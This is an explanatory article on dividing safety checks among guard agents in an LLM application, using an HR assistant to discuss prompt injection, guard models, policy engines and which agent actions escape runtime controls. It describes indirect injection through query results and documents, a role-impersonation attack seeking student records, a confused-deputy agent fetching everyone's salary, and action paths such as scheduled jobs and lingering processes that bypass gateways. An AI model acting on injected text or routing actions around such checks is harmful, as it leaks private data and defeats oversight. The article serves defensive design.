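# Dividing safety checks among agents in an LLM application, and resolving conflicts between them

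## What the safety checks are and why they might be divided

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An LLM application is the software that passes a person's request to the model and returns the answer or carries out the actions the model proposes. Its developers must decide who may use it and how much, what may reach the model, which data the model may see, and what may come out. A check is any test that a request, a piece of data, an answer or an action must pass before it goes further. Developers can give all the checks to one component, or give each check to a separate checking agent, which works from its own inputs and returns a verdict (allow, change, ask for confirmation, or block) with a reason. If the checks are divided this way, an orchestrator determines which ones run and in what order, and collects the verdicts. Verdicts on the same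 request can conflict, so the application also needs a way to choose between them.

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but an application may need more protection than that. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, a group of security practitioners, publishes a ranked list of the risks to LLM applications. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project's leaders advise developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when that happens.

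### The path of one request

Suppose a company has an HR assistant that answers questions from policy documents, queries the payroll database and sends email. The assistant gets 100,000 requests a day, of which 500 break company policy. These figures are invented.

An employee asks an LLM application how many days of leave she has left and wants the figure emailed to her manager. The application receives her message along with her login session. Its code assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, her message and a few passages from the leave policy. The model is the acting agent, since it does the user's task and has tools to do it with. It produces a tool call, a structured request for the application to run a payroll query. The application runs the query and adds the result to the prompt. The model then produces a second call, to send the email, and finally an answer for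 the employee. There are five kinds of safety checks along this path, and most of them occur more than once.

| Job | Where it falls | In the HR assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access control | At login, and again at each tool call | May this employee open this payroll record? |
| Traffic control | At the entrance, and around the loop of model and tools | Has one account sent too many requests, or one request set off too many queries? |
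| Input screening | Before any text reaches the model | Does the message, a document or a query result contain something the model must not act on? |
| Data handling | Wherever data moves, including logs | Should the application mask a bank account number before passing the text on? |
| Output checking | Before an answer appears or a tool runs | Is the answer correct and permitted, and should this email go to this address? |

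Input screening covers more than what the user types because of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a message or document as an instruction. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man attributes the problem to many LLM systems processing instructions and data together. It calls the injection direct when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect when the text is inside something the model reads. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a design from Oracle, describes an application similar to the HR assistant, in which one agent queries a database and another emails a summary. An instruction planted in a query result could send private records to the wrong person. A check on the user's message would miss that instruction because it runs before the query result is returned.

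*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an action can be dangerous when every input is trustworthy, so even perfect input screening would not be enough. For example, a model answering an honest request for the team's leave figures could draft an email with the whole salary file attached, and only a check on that email before it is sent would catch the mistake.

Software vendors often sort checks by the stage at which they run instead of by job. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation of a widely known toolkit, lists checks on user input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and output. Data handling therefore appears twice, as masking of personal data in input and removal of sensitive data from output. Access and traffic control have no stage of their own. Kachuee and colleagues likewise leave access control, authentication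 and tool permissions to conventional security engineering, which they say their checks do not replace. A company that installs a "guardrail" product may therefore still have to handle two of the five jobs itself.

OWASP's list gives a rough idea of how much each job matters to practitioners. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten risks of the 2026 edition, starting with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (too much power for a system to act on its own). Prompt injection is mainly a job for input screening and disclosure mainly one for data handling, while excessive agency involves both access control and checks on proposed actions. Unbounded consumption, the exhaustion of resources and money, rose four places and is a job for traffic control. Supply chain risks and data poisoning mostly arise before any request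 arrives, so checks on single requests do little about them.

The ranking is based mostly on opinion. Help Net Security reports that practitioners' votes carried 75% of the weight and data from 6,639 incidents carried the other 25%. Prompt injection came first despite few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low number to organisations' efforts to block it. That may be right, but the number could also be low because the risk is smaller than the ranking suggests.

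### Two kinds of error

A false refusal is a legitimate request or action that a check blocks. A miss is a violating request, answer or action that a check lets through. In the HR assistant, refusing an employee's question about her own sick pay is a false refusal, and telling an employee someone else's salary is a miss. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, blocking all 100,000 requests would prevent every miss but cause 99,500 false refusals.

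Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, measured both on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. With a check on the input and another on the output, both using the model GPT-3.5-turbo, the system blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones. Without the checks the figure for harmful prompts was 93%. These are good results on a balanced test. The HR assistant's traffic is nothing like balanced, and the same rates would give it

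- misses: 1% of 500 = 5 a day (35 without the checks)
- false refusals: 2% of 99,500 = 1,990 a day

so that of the 2,485 requests blocked each day, only one in five would have broken policy. The real figures would differ, probably for the worse on misses. Rebedea and colleagues took the harmful prompts with the highest harm scores, and those should be easier to spot than a polite question about a colleague's pay.

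Studies of deliberate attacks usually report the attack success rate, the share of adversarial test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate doesn't count false refusals, so Kachuee and colleagues also report success on harmless tasks. Models from different developers can tend towards different errors. In tests from *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, one model treated a bare request to go ahead as authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation, while models from two other families required confirmation even for legitimate deletions.

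### Four kinds of checker

A rule in code compares a case with conditions a programmer wrote, such as that the employee number in the payroll query must match the one in the login session. The same case always gets the same verdict. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), on models that operate a web browser, puts safety rules in the code that executes actions, where the model cannot override them whatever text it has read. For example, an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce can reach only the two sites it needs. This kind of checker works only if someone can write the condition, and nobody has a short rule for identifying an email that humiliates a colleague.

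A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to distinguish safe text from unsafe text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Meta built from a language model with 7 billion parameters. Staff labelled 13,997 prompts and responses as safe or as belonging to one of six categories of harm, and three quarters of these were used for training. The classifier returns "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories if the text is unsafe. The probability of the first word serves as a score. The categories cover harms such as violence and illegal weapons but not payroll secrecy, so the HR company would have to describe its own categories to the classifier or train it further. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the classifier's reliability then depends on how well the underlying model understands the categories, and is not guaranteed.

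A prompted language model needs no special training to act as a safety check. A general-purpose model receives a policy in ordinary words, along with the case, and returns a judgement. The output check in NeMo Guardrails, for example, prompts a model to answer yes or no to whether the text is legal, ethical and harmless. A developer can change the policy by editing a sentence, but every case requires a model call, and the verdict can change when the same case is checked again. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* notes that "a single run is not a measurement" and therefore asks evaluators of any such control to report the variation between runs.

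A tool-using agent can fetch evidence that the case does not contain. *Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications* (2026) describes a design in which a "commander" agent sends the user's prompt to a security agent, gets an answer from a business agent, and sends that answer to the security agent as well. The security agent consults a stored body of knowledge before it replies, and the commander accepts or rejects the answer based on that reply. In the HR assistant, such a checker could look up whether the recipient of an email manages the employee. A rule could do the same if someone had foreseen the need, so a tool-using checker is mainly useful for questions nobody foresaw. The checker also needs its own permissions, and anything it looks up might contain an injection.

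The four kinds of checker overlap (Llama Guard is a language model trained to act as a classifier), and people in this field use the word "agent" loosely for all of them. Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, present a system of three agents for finding satellite images and describe one, called Guardrail, as a "deterministic policy executor" around a probabilistic model. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, separate two meanings of the word: AI that acts on behalf of someone else, and AI that takes an active part in achieving a user's goals. A counter that stops the hundredth request in a minute fits neither meaning. Kachuee and colleagues use the name "experts" for prompted models that others would call agents. A product advertised as having five security agents may consist of five short scripts. The term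 "checking agent" refers to a role that any of the four kinds of checker can fill.

### From one filter to many

Early chat applications could reuse filters built to moderate posts on websites. Inan and colleagues argued that these were a poor fit because they did not distinguish users' questions from models' answers, which carry different risks. They also noted that each filter enforced one fixed policy, and that customers could send it text but not retrain it. Llama Guard (December 2023) still examined only the conversation, but it treated prompts and responses as two tasks for a single model, distinguished by the wording of the instruction alone.

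NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that NVIDIA released before Llama Guard, works differently. Developers write the sequence of steps themselves in a small language called Colang. For example, they can have the application run a check on each message and, if a message fails, replace the reply with a fixed text. In tests by Rebedea and colleagues, the input and output checks together were much more robust than either alone. They still advised against relying on the toolkit by itself, especially for safety, and wanted it to supplement the model's training.

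The next step was to specialise the checks. *Multimodal Guardrails*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, places a layer of checks between the model and everything else. It allows for a set of guardrails, each responsible for one kind of interaction, such as retrieving data or calling an outside service. MAS-Guard is a full version of this idea. For each event, such as a message arriving or a tool returning a result, the system selects the experts that apply to that type of event and runs them in parallel. One looks for injected instructions in user messages, another looks for them in tool results, and a third judges whether the user's intent supports an action that would change something. A control plane above them, which does much of an orchestrator's work, holds the rules on which agents may communicate and what each may send or receive. The system reduced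 the overall attack success rate by 71.5% to 86.3% compared with agents that had no added protection, which is stronger evidence for adding checks than for dividing them.

### Reasons for and against dividing

The five jobs need different information and permissions. A screen for abusive messages needs only the message. A checker judging the email to the manager needs the draft, the recipient and the employee's original request, and a payroll rule needs the login session. A checker that recognises leaked salaries may have to read salaries, and it would be unwise to give that access to the component that handles hostile text. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* applies an old principle of financial control, that nobody should both propose and approve a payment. In its design, a planner drafts actions, a policy gate rules on them, an executor performs only approved actions, and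 an auditor reviews the record on a schedule. An industry analysis cited in the paper notes that this separation breaks down when agents can route approvals through one another.

Speed and ownership are also reasons to divide the checks. A request limit needs only a counter, so it can stop a flood of requests before the company pays for any model calls, whereas a checker that consults documents cannot. The platform team sets the limits, HR knows who may see what, and a privacy officer is responsible for personal data, so separate checks let each of them change a rule without reopening the others. Kachuee and colleagues stress that the owner of an application has to make these judgements and keep them current, since a policy that is too loose allows unsafe behaviour and one that is too strict suppresses legitimate work.

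The first drawback of dividing the checks is delay. The 2023 version of NeMo Guardrails took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain model call, because it steered each conversation through three calls, each of which needed the result of the one before. Running checks in parallel, as MAS-Guard does, shortens the wait, but the company still pays for every call.

Separate checkers can also give conflicting results. When a manager asks for her team's salaries, a privacy screen may flag the request as a violation even though the access rule allows it. False refusals also accumulate if any one check can block a request. If five checks each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. In the HR assistant, that is about 4,900 people a day, instead of 995 with a single check.

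Dividing the checks among several agents also adds ways for them to fail. A checker may crash or answer too late, and someone has to decide beforehand what happens then. The current version of MAS-Guard has an optional deadline, and if it expires, the system cancels the outstanding checks and lets the event through. Checkers can also fail together, and Liu and colleagues list correlated failures among the hazards of multi-agent systems. Five prompted checkers that share one underlying model, for example, may well miss the same request for the same reason.

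## Choosing which checks to separate and where to put them

Developers can choose checks more safely by starting from the company's own policies than by buying a guardrail product for each risk, which might leave some policies with two checks and others with none. For each policy, the developer asks whether code can check compliance, what information the check needs, and who owns the policy. The answers largely determine whether to use code, a classifier or a language model, and where on the request's path to run the check.

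### From policies to checks

The HR company might write down eight policies for its assistant and fill in the answers like this:

| Policy | Decided by | Information needed | Owner | Where the check runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees may open only their own payroll record, and managers their team's | Code | Login session, record number, organisation chart | HR | Before the payroll query |
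| No account may exceed its hourly number of requests | Code | A counter | Platform team | At the entrance |
| Bank account numbers must stay out of logs | Code | The log entry | Privacy officer | Before the application writes the log |
| Emails about pay may go only to people entitled to the figures | Code | Recipient, organisation chart | HR | Before the email leaves |
| Messages must not be abusive | Classifier | The message | HR | Before the model reads it |
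| Text in messages, documents and query results must not redirect the assistant | Classifier | That text, the employee's request | Security team | Before the model reads it |
| An email may contain only what the employee asked to send | Prompted model | The request, the draft | Privacy officer | Before the email leaves |
| Answers about leave must agree with the leave policy | Prompted model | The answer, the policy passages | HR | Before the answer appears |

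Code can check a policy that depends only on facts the application already holds, such as who has logged in and which payroll record a query names. Deciding whether a message is abusive takes judgement, and hand-written rules can be a poor substitute for it. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a layer of checks on agents' actions, reports that such rules were right 48% of the time on a realistic set of unfamiliar actions. A strong general-purpose model was right about 84–85% of the time and blocked almost nothing legitimate. Small models caught about as many bad actions as large ones but raised more false alarms.

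Some policies need a little rewording before code can decide them. Deciding whether an email is "about pay" takes judgement, but code can check whether the assistant ran a payroll query earlier in the same request. If the company treats every email drafted after such a query as an email about pay, a rule can compare the recipient with the organisation chart. The rule will occasionally stop a harmless email, such as one asking a colleague to cover a shift, but its verdict does not depend on the email's wording.

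The information a check needs also determines how early it can run. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue from this in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and to leave people alone during rest periods. A check can compare the robot's plan with the rest periods before the robot moves. Detecting that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure requires current information about the building, and keeping the robot's speed within bounds requires a check that runs while it moves. The HR assistant has similar stages, since neither the query result nor the draft email exists when the employee's message arrives.

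This argument is about timing, and Bensalem and colleagues say the benchmark results they cite are consistent with it but don't prove it. It is a good reason to run checks at several points but a weaker reason to use several checkers, because one model run at every stage would have the necessary information each time. Bensalem and colleagues accept that a single component could reproduce their three stages internally.

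Policy owners can change their rules independently only if their instructions are separate. If HR and the privacy officer share one prompt, an edit by HR may change the model's decisions about personal data, so someone has to test both policies again.

### How MAS-Guard divides the work

MAS-Guard, the Oracle design, is the most fully described system that assigns checks this way. The type of event determines which of its three local experts run, and each expert receives only part of the event. The expert on user messages gets only the latest message, while the expert on tool results gets the tool result and the latest user message, for context on the task.

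The expert on actions gets the earlier conversation and the definitions of the tools that the agent wants to call. It runs only if at least one of the calls might change something, and any tool that a developer hasn't marked as read-only counts as one that might. The expert checks whether the action fits the user's intent, but not whether the destination is permitted. In the HR assistant, it could catch an email that the employee never asked for. It would probably miss a requested email that the model addressed to the wrong manager, so the company would still need its recipient rule.

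All three experts are the same language model, Gemma-4-26B, with different prompts. A different model does the user's task. Kachuee and colleagues tuned the prompts automatically on 2,200 samples from other benchmarks, requiring that the experts wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless cases.

Local experts can't determine what an agent is supposed to do in a particular company, so the application's owner writes a contract, called an Agent Charter, for each role. The charter describes the agent's objective, the message formats it accepts and produces, the kinds of content and topics it must avoid, and the capabilities it may use, such as internet access. One sample charter, for an agent that sends notifications, prohibits sending them to recipients the authorised task doesn't name or including private data the notification doesn't need.

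The control plane connects the charters to the running application. It records which charter each agent has, which routes between agents are permitted, and what happens when a message takes an unlisted route. Code checks routes, formats and capabilities, and a model checks roles and topics. Kachuee and colleagues prefer code wherever it can check a requirement. A message on a permitted route still goes through the other checks, and if several verdicts apply, the most restrictive one takes precedence.

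Kachuee and colleagues tested the system on six benchmarks, four with several cooperating agents and two with a single agent. Together these contain 6,615 adversarial cases and 1,850 harmless ones. They used three models in turn as the acting agent: GPT-5.6-Terra from OpenAI, Muse-Glimmer-30B from Meta and Grok-4.3 from SpaceXAI.

| Acting model | Attack success, no added checks | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Success on harmless tasks, no added checks | Success on harmless tasks, MAS-Guard |
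| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

MAS-Guard had the lowest overall attack success rate of the nine defences compared, and its losses on harmless tasks stayed within the limit its designers had set.

Kachuee and colleagues also switched off parts of the system, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the acting model. This experiment is more useful for deciding how to divide checks. The middle column below gives their overall figures. The right-hand column combines their results for the four multi-agent benchmarks in the same way, weighting each benchmark by its number of adversarial cases.

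| Checks switched on | Attack success, all six benchmarks | Attack success, four multi-agent benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.1% | 14.0% |
| Code checks alone | 26.4% | 13.3% |
| Role and topic checks alone | 21.7% | 5.5% |
| Local experts alone | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| All | 4.8% | 5.0% |

Where several agents cooperate, the role and topic checks account for most of the protection. In the overall figures, the local experts account for nearly all of it, but more than half of the adversarial cases come from the two single-agent benchmarks, where agents have no messages to exchange. For one of these, Kachuee and colleagues installed no role or topic rules. The HR assistant has one acting agent, so its developers should probably begin with local checks on messages, query results and actions. If they later split it into a payroll agent and an email agent, charters become much more valuable.

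One test case shows what a charter adds. The task was to prepare a quiz for one student, and an attacker posing as a director of e-learning turned it into a request for every student's records. The local experts let the request through, and so did the code checks, because its format and capability were both valid, but the role check blocked it. Role checks can also block harmless requests, as one did with a document request that contained only permitted fields.

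The code checks helped by only 0.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the attacks used permitted routes, valid formats and available tools, so they broke none of the rules the code checked. This result is weak evidence about code checks in the HR assistant, whose most important rules concern who may open which payroll record. MAS-Guard leaves such rules to ordinary access control, which the benchmarks did not test.

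Results would probably be worse in a real company. Kachuee and colleagues tested their own system, and they rebuilt one of the benchmarks because the version available to them had no code or data. They keep the experts' exact prompts private to make evasion harder, which also makes the tests hard to repeat. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote the charters and control-plane settings from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases outside the test set. That is a reasonable stand-in for an owner who knows the application well and has examples of what goes wrong. But in the data-leak benchmark, each case's charter drew on the scenario's own list of fields the agents could and could not share. An HR department could write such a list for leave balances, but could hardly write one for every question employees might ask.

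### Actions that never reach a check

MAS-Guard also depends on a trustworthy orchestration layer that can intercept every event. MAS-Guard can check what goes into a third-party agent and what comes out, but not what the agent does internally. The same problem can arise within a company's own application. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines which actions runtime controls cover. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight designs that differ in where the controls sit. The designs range from no controls, through gateways and checks inside the agent's own software, to controls in the operating-system kernel, the core program through which all other programs open files and network connections.

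The principle is simple: a check can evaluate an action only if the action passes through the place where the check runs. Suppose the HR company puts a gateway in front of its payroll server. The gateway can inspect every query that the assistant sends to that server over the network. If the code of some other tool writes a file or opens a connection of its own, nothing crosses the gateway and no check runs. Toyoda and colleagues worked out the result for each combination of path and design, and four of the eight designs show the range:

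| Where the check runs | Paths it always checks, of 15 | What it can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway for tool calls over the network | 1 | Full content of each call |
| The same, with local tool servers behind it and direct network access blocked | 3, with 1 more blocked outright | Full content of each call |
| Permission checks in the agent's own software | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
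| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, history of processes |

Coverage increases down the table, but the kernel provides the least meaningful information. A kernel-level control can record that a program opened a salary file but not which employee's request led to it, and it also picks up activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

Five paths escape every placement above the kernel:

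- file and network operations that a tool's own code performs directly
- requests through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- processes that keep running after the tool call has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent

Combining a gateway with checks inside the agent's software lets the checks inspect more, but it does not help with these five, because they pass through neither the gateway nor the agent's software.

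Most of this comes from analysis. Toyoda and colleagues measured only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over the network, tool calls to a server on the same machine, direct operations by a tool's code, and direct network connections. They replayed the same 15 actions across these paths in every run, without a language model, and compared each control's log with the record of a separate kernel sensor. Above the kernel, the results matched the analysis. With a gateway and the agent's own permission checks together, all seven tool calls received a verdict, and the other eight actions took effect without one. Of the five paths that escape, the test included only direct operations by a tool's code, so the claim about the other four is untested.

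ActPlane, the kernel-level control tested in the study, covered less than its position would allow. It checked seven of the 15 actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. A control in the kernel covers only the operations that its developers have connected it to, so 13 paths is the most it could cover. The study also measured only whether a control evaluated an action, not whether the verdict was correct, so a badly written policy could still have allowed an action that was checked.

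In addition to its list of policies, a developer therefore needs a list of all the ways the assistant can act. The HR assistant has to query payroll and send email. It does not need a command line, a scheduler or open internet access, and removing these eliminates several ways to act without adding a checker. In the tests, blocking direct network access stopped both direct network actions. The payroll tool's code is harder to restrict because it must be able to reach the database. The company can review that code, or monitor it from the kernel and accept less useful information.

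### One general guard instead of several

A company could avoid much of this sorting by using one general guard model for everything that calls for judgement. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *UniGuard*. They observe that a guard trained on one type of input often fails on others, even when the harm is the same, so developers have to assemble "a zoo of guardrails". For example, the same attempt to obtain someone's salary might appear as a question in the chat or as a tool call deep in the record of an agent's work.

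Their remedy is to train a guard on the same case in several forms. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used a language model to turn them into conversations and records of agents at work, alongside the original prompts and responses. Training pushes the guard to represent a case the same way in every form. It also penalises the guard for being very confident about one form of a case while giving the correct answer a low probability in the others, and this penalty is heavier than the one for excessive doubt. This matters if the application passes only uncertain cases to a person, because nobody would then review the guard's confident mistakes.

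The resulting model has only 0.6 billion parameters. Pham and colleagues measured it with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guard misses unsafe cases or flags safe ones. On three benchmarks that differ in format or policy from the training data, it averaged 45 points more than the guard they started from. That guard was built to moderate prompts and responses, so there was a lot of room for improvement. AgentDoG, a specialist in records of agents' actions, still scored highest on its own type of benchmark, but it was weaker at applying written policies. PolicyGuard, a specialist in policies, failed on the agent records. Similarly, in the MAS-Guard tests, ToolSafe, a model that judges tool calls, cut attack success from 44.6% to 4.3% on a benchmark of malicious tool use, but only from 24.0% to 22.2% on one where malicious instructions spread between agents.

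These comparisons are between a broadly trained guard and narrowly trained ones, so they can't show what happens when both have the same training data. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair test in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They collected 32,460 conversations from nine datasets and labelled them with 15 categories of harm. Three language models proposed the labels, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. In the specialised system, a router reads each conversation and passes it to one or more of five small expert guards, or to none if it looks harmless. The table compares the largest version of this system with a single guard that has the same base model as the router and the same training data.

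| | Single guard | Router with five experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct safe/unsafe verdicts, familiar sources | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| F1 for naming the category of harm, familiar sources | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| Correct safe/unsafe verdicts, unfamiliar sources | 81.5% | 87.1% |

Dividing the checks made almost no difference on familiar sources but clearly helped on unfamiliar ones. However, another single guard, a version of Llama Guard with the same training, reached 84.8% on the unfamiliar sources and was about as good at finding unsafe cases, so the choice of base model accounts for part of the gap.

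Training on the right categories mattered far more than dividing the work. Mo and colleagues raised the single guard's score for naming the category of harm from 26.6 to 70.5 by training it. Splitting the task among experts added half a point. *Fence* (2026) similarly reports that small guards trained for one application did better than a prompted general-purpose model, at lower cost. It attributes this to the difficulty of capturing a particular application's constraints in a single general prompt. But the small guards had both special training and a narrower task, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

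Specialists are easier to extend than a single guard. When a new threat appears, Mo and colleagues train one more expert, leave the others unchanged and adjust the router. In their tests, this preserved performance on the older categories better than training a single guard on each new category in turn. But the router is a weak point, because a harmful conversation that it mistakes for a harmless one never reaches an expert. With the smallest router, 86.3% of the system's verdicts on familiar sources were correct, compared with 87.4% for a single guard of the same size.

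A company might also do without a separate guard model. At each layer of its network, a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Meyoyan and Del Corro (*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, 2026) train a small classifier, or probe, on the hidden states of the model that is already answering the user. The probe summarises the words within each layer, then combines the layers into one verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", the application can stop before the first word of the answer appears.

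The best version of the probe scored an F1 of 88.55 on a large safety benchmark, against 88.9 for WildGuard, a separate guard with 7 billion parameters. The acting model took 26 milliseconds to process a prompt and produce one token (a word or part of a word) on its own, 40 with the probe, and between 88 and 123 when a separate guard ran first. The difference would be a small part of the wait for an assistant that writes whole paragraphs, but the probe would also save the company the memory that a second model needs.

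Despite these figures, the probe has limited uses. Meyoyan and Del Corro tested it on classifying text, not on judging tool calls or comparing an email with the request behind it. On one benchmark, its F1 fell from 84.5 to 72.9 when it was trained on data from a different source, though this was still above WildGuard's 70.8. They warn that it may fail silently on new kinds of harm, and it needs further training to follow a new policy. It also needs access to the acting model's hidden states, which companies that use a model through an online service usually don't have. Because the probe can't detect what the acting model doesn't represent, it is a less independent check than a separate model would be.

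For the HR assistant, the evidence supports running checks at many points with few models. The four policies that code can decide should stay as separate rules, since each is short and runs at a different point. One classifier, trained on the company's own examples, could screen text for both abuse and injected instructions, and the application could run it again on every document and query result. One prompted model could check both emails and answers about leave, with separate instructions that HR and the privacy officer can each edit. The eight policies would then need two guard models. A weakness in a shared model can affect two checks at once, so the company should at least choose a guard model different from the one that drafts the emails, as Kachuee and colleagues did.

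## Controlling access and traffic

The first two policies on the HR company's list determine who may open a payroll record and how many requests an account may make. Code can decide both if it knows who is asking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two steps that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who or what sent a request, and authorisation decides whether that sender may do what it requests. The HR assistant can authenticate itself to the payroll server with a valid credential and still have no right to the record it requests.

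### Whose rights a tool call carries

An assistant that answers employees' questions about pay is easiest to build if its account can read every payroll record. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a case in which an employee with no access to the HR database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, runs the query. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its own greater rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term goes back at least to a 1988 paper by N. Hardy, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites. The remedy is for the agent to act with the user's permissions instead of its own.

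A developer could achieve this by letting the assistant log in as the employee, but then the payroll server couldn't tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation instead, with a credential that names both the user who granted the authority and the agent that acts on it. The server can then apply the limits on each of them. The task sets a third limit:

rights of a tool call = rights of the user ∩ rights of the agent ∩ needs of the task

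The intersection (∩) contains only what all three have in common. A manager may be allowed to see her team's salaries, but the assistant doesn't need them to answer a question about her own leave, so it should not be able to fetch them while answering. This is the principle of least privilege, under which each component has only the rights its current work requires.

The same limits should apply when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the company later splits the assistant into a payroll agent and an email agent. The email agent has no access to salaries, but it could ask the payroll agent for them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent asked in this way is likely to comply, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires that every agent's authority be cryptographically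 traceable to a grant from a human. It also notes that a compromised sub-agent with overly broad rights can do damage well beyond its own task.

Some tasks, such as a monthly reminder about unused leave, run without a user present. Microsoft's open-source *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) gives each agent an identity with a named human sponsor who is accountable for it. The reminder job needs only leave balances and email addresses, so it shouldn't inherit all of its sponsor's rights.

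### One decision about a salary

Dana manages the payments team. She asks the assistant what Omar, a colleague in another team, earns, and the model drafts a call to the salary tool with Omar's employee number. Before the tool runs, the application assembles a description of the request:

| Part of the request | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Dana, acting through the HR assistant | The signed credential |
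| Action | Read a salary | The name of the tool |
| Resource | Omar's payroll record; his manager is Lee | The employee number in the call, then the organisation chart |
| Context | The time, and what the assistant has already done for Dana | The application's own records |

A policy engine compares this description with the company's rules. Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, is designed for such rules and calls the subject the "principal". As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each rule either permits or forbids something, names the principals, actions and resources it covers, and may add conditions. The company's rule could be:

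```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ReadSalary", resource)
when { resource.employee == principal || resource.manager == principal };
```

The two bars mean "or". Dana is neither Omar nor his manager, so the rule doesn't apply. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the tool doesn't run, and the model receives a refusal that it can relay to Dana. If she had asked about Priya, who is on her team, the second condition would have been true and the query would have run.

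The model supplied only the employee number. The engine takes the name of Omar's manager from the organisation chart, so its verdict would be the same even if Dana or an injected instruction claimed that she managed him. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction for a shop, where a customer's status comes from a signed credential that the model can't alter. The model does supply the size of an order, so a rule can only restrict it to acceptable values. Such a rule limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't ensure a correct answer. If Dana asks about Priya and the model looks up Tom, who is also on her team, the rule allows the query.

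The rule also fails to stop some injections. Suppose Dana asks for a summary of a document that contains an instruction to look up her team's salaries. She is entitled to see them, so the salary rule permits the query. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that the decision should also depend on the source of the content that prompted the action. Another option is to enforce the third limit in the formula, the needs of the task.

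### Policy engines in code

In Microsoft's toolkit, a developer attaches policies to an agent, and the engine intercepts each tool call before it runs. The example in mosiddi's post makes an agent read-only, limits it to 100 calls a minute, and requires two people to approve any deletion within 30 minutes. The engine first compares the call with configurable patterns. It then uses a classifier to detect dangerous intent however the call is worded, so some decisions don't come from fixed rules. The toolkit's patterns are samples that the company using it must review and adapt. Like any gateway, the engine can check only the calls that pass through it.

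Cedar's designers limited the language's flexibility so that software can analyse its rules. They left out loops, for example, and proved important properties of the language with a proof assistant, as *Cedar* (2024) reports. AWS has offered Cedar rules for agents' tool calls as a finished product since March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The analysis can detect a rule that permits everything, or one that permits nothing because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum".

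It can also show the effect of an edit. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An editor narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but the rule now permits an order of 73 limited-edition items, which it used to deny. An HR department could make the same mistake with an exception for executives' salaries.

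Neither engine can determine in advance what each task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has a language model write the rules for each task and code enforce them. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then specifies which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and the code blocks every other call. As the agent gathers more information, the model may propose new rules. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to email her leave balance to her manager. The first rules might allow an email to any colleague. Once the assistant has looked up the manager's address, new rules can allow only that address.

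A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the new rules with the old ones. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow. If the new rules P′ satisfy

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

then they allow nothing that P did not, and Progent adopts them automatically. Otherwise somebody must approve the change. An injected instruction can still trick the model into proposing a new right, but the proposal alone doesn't grant it.

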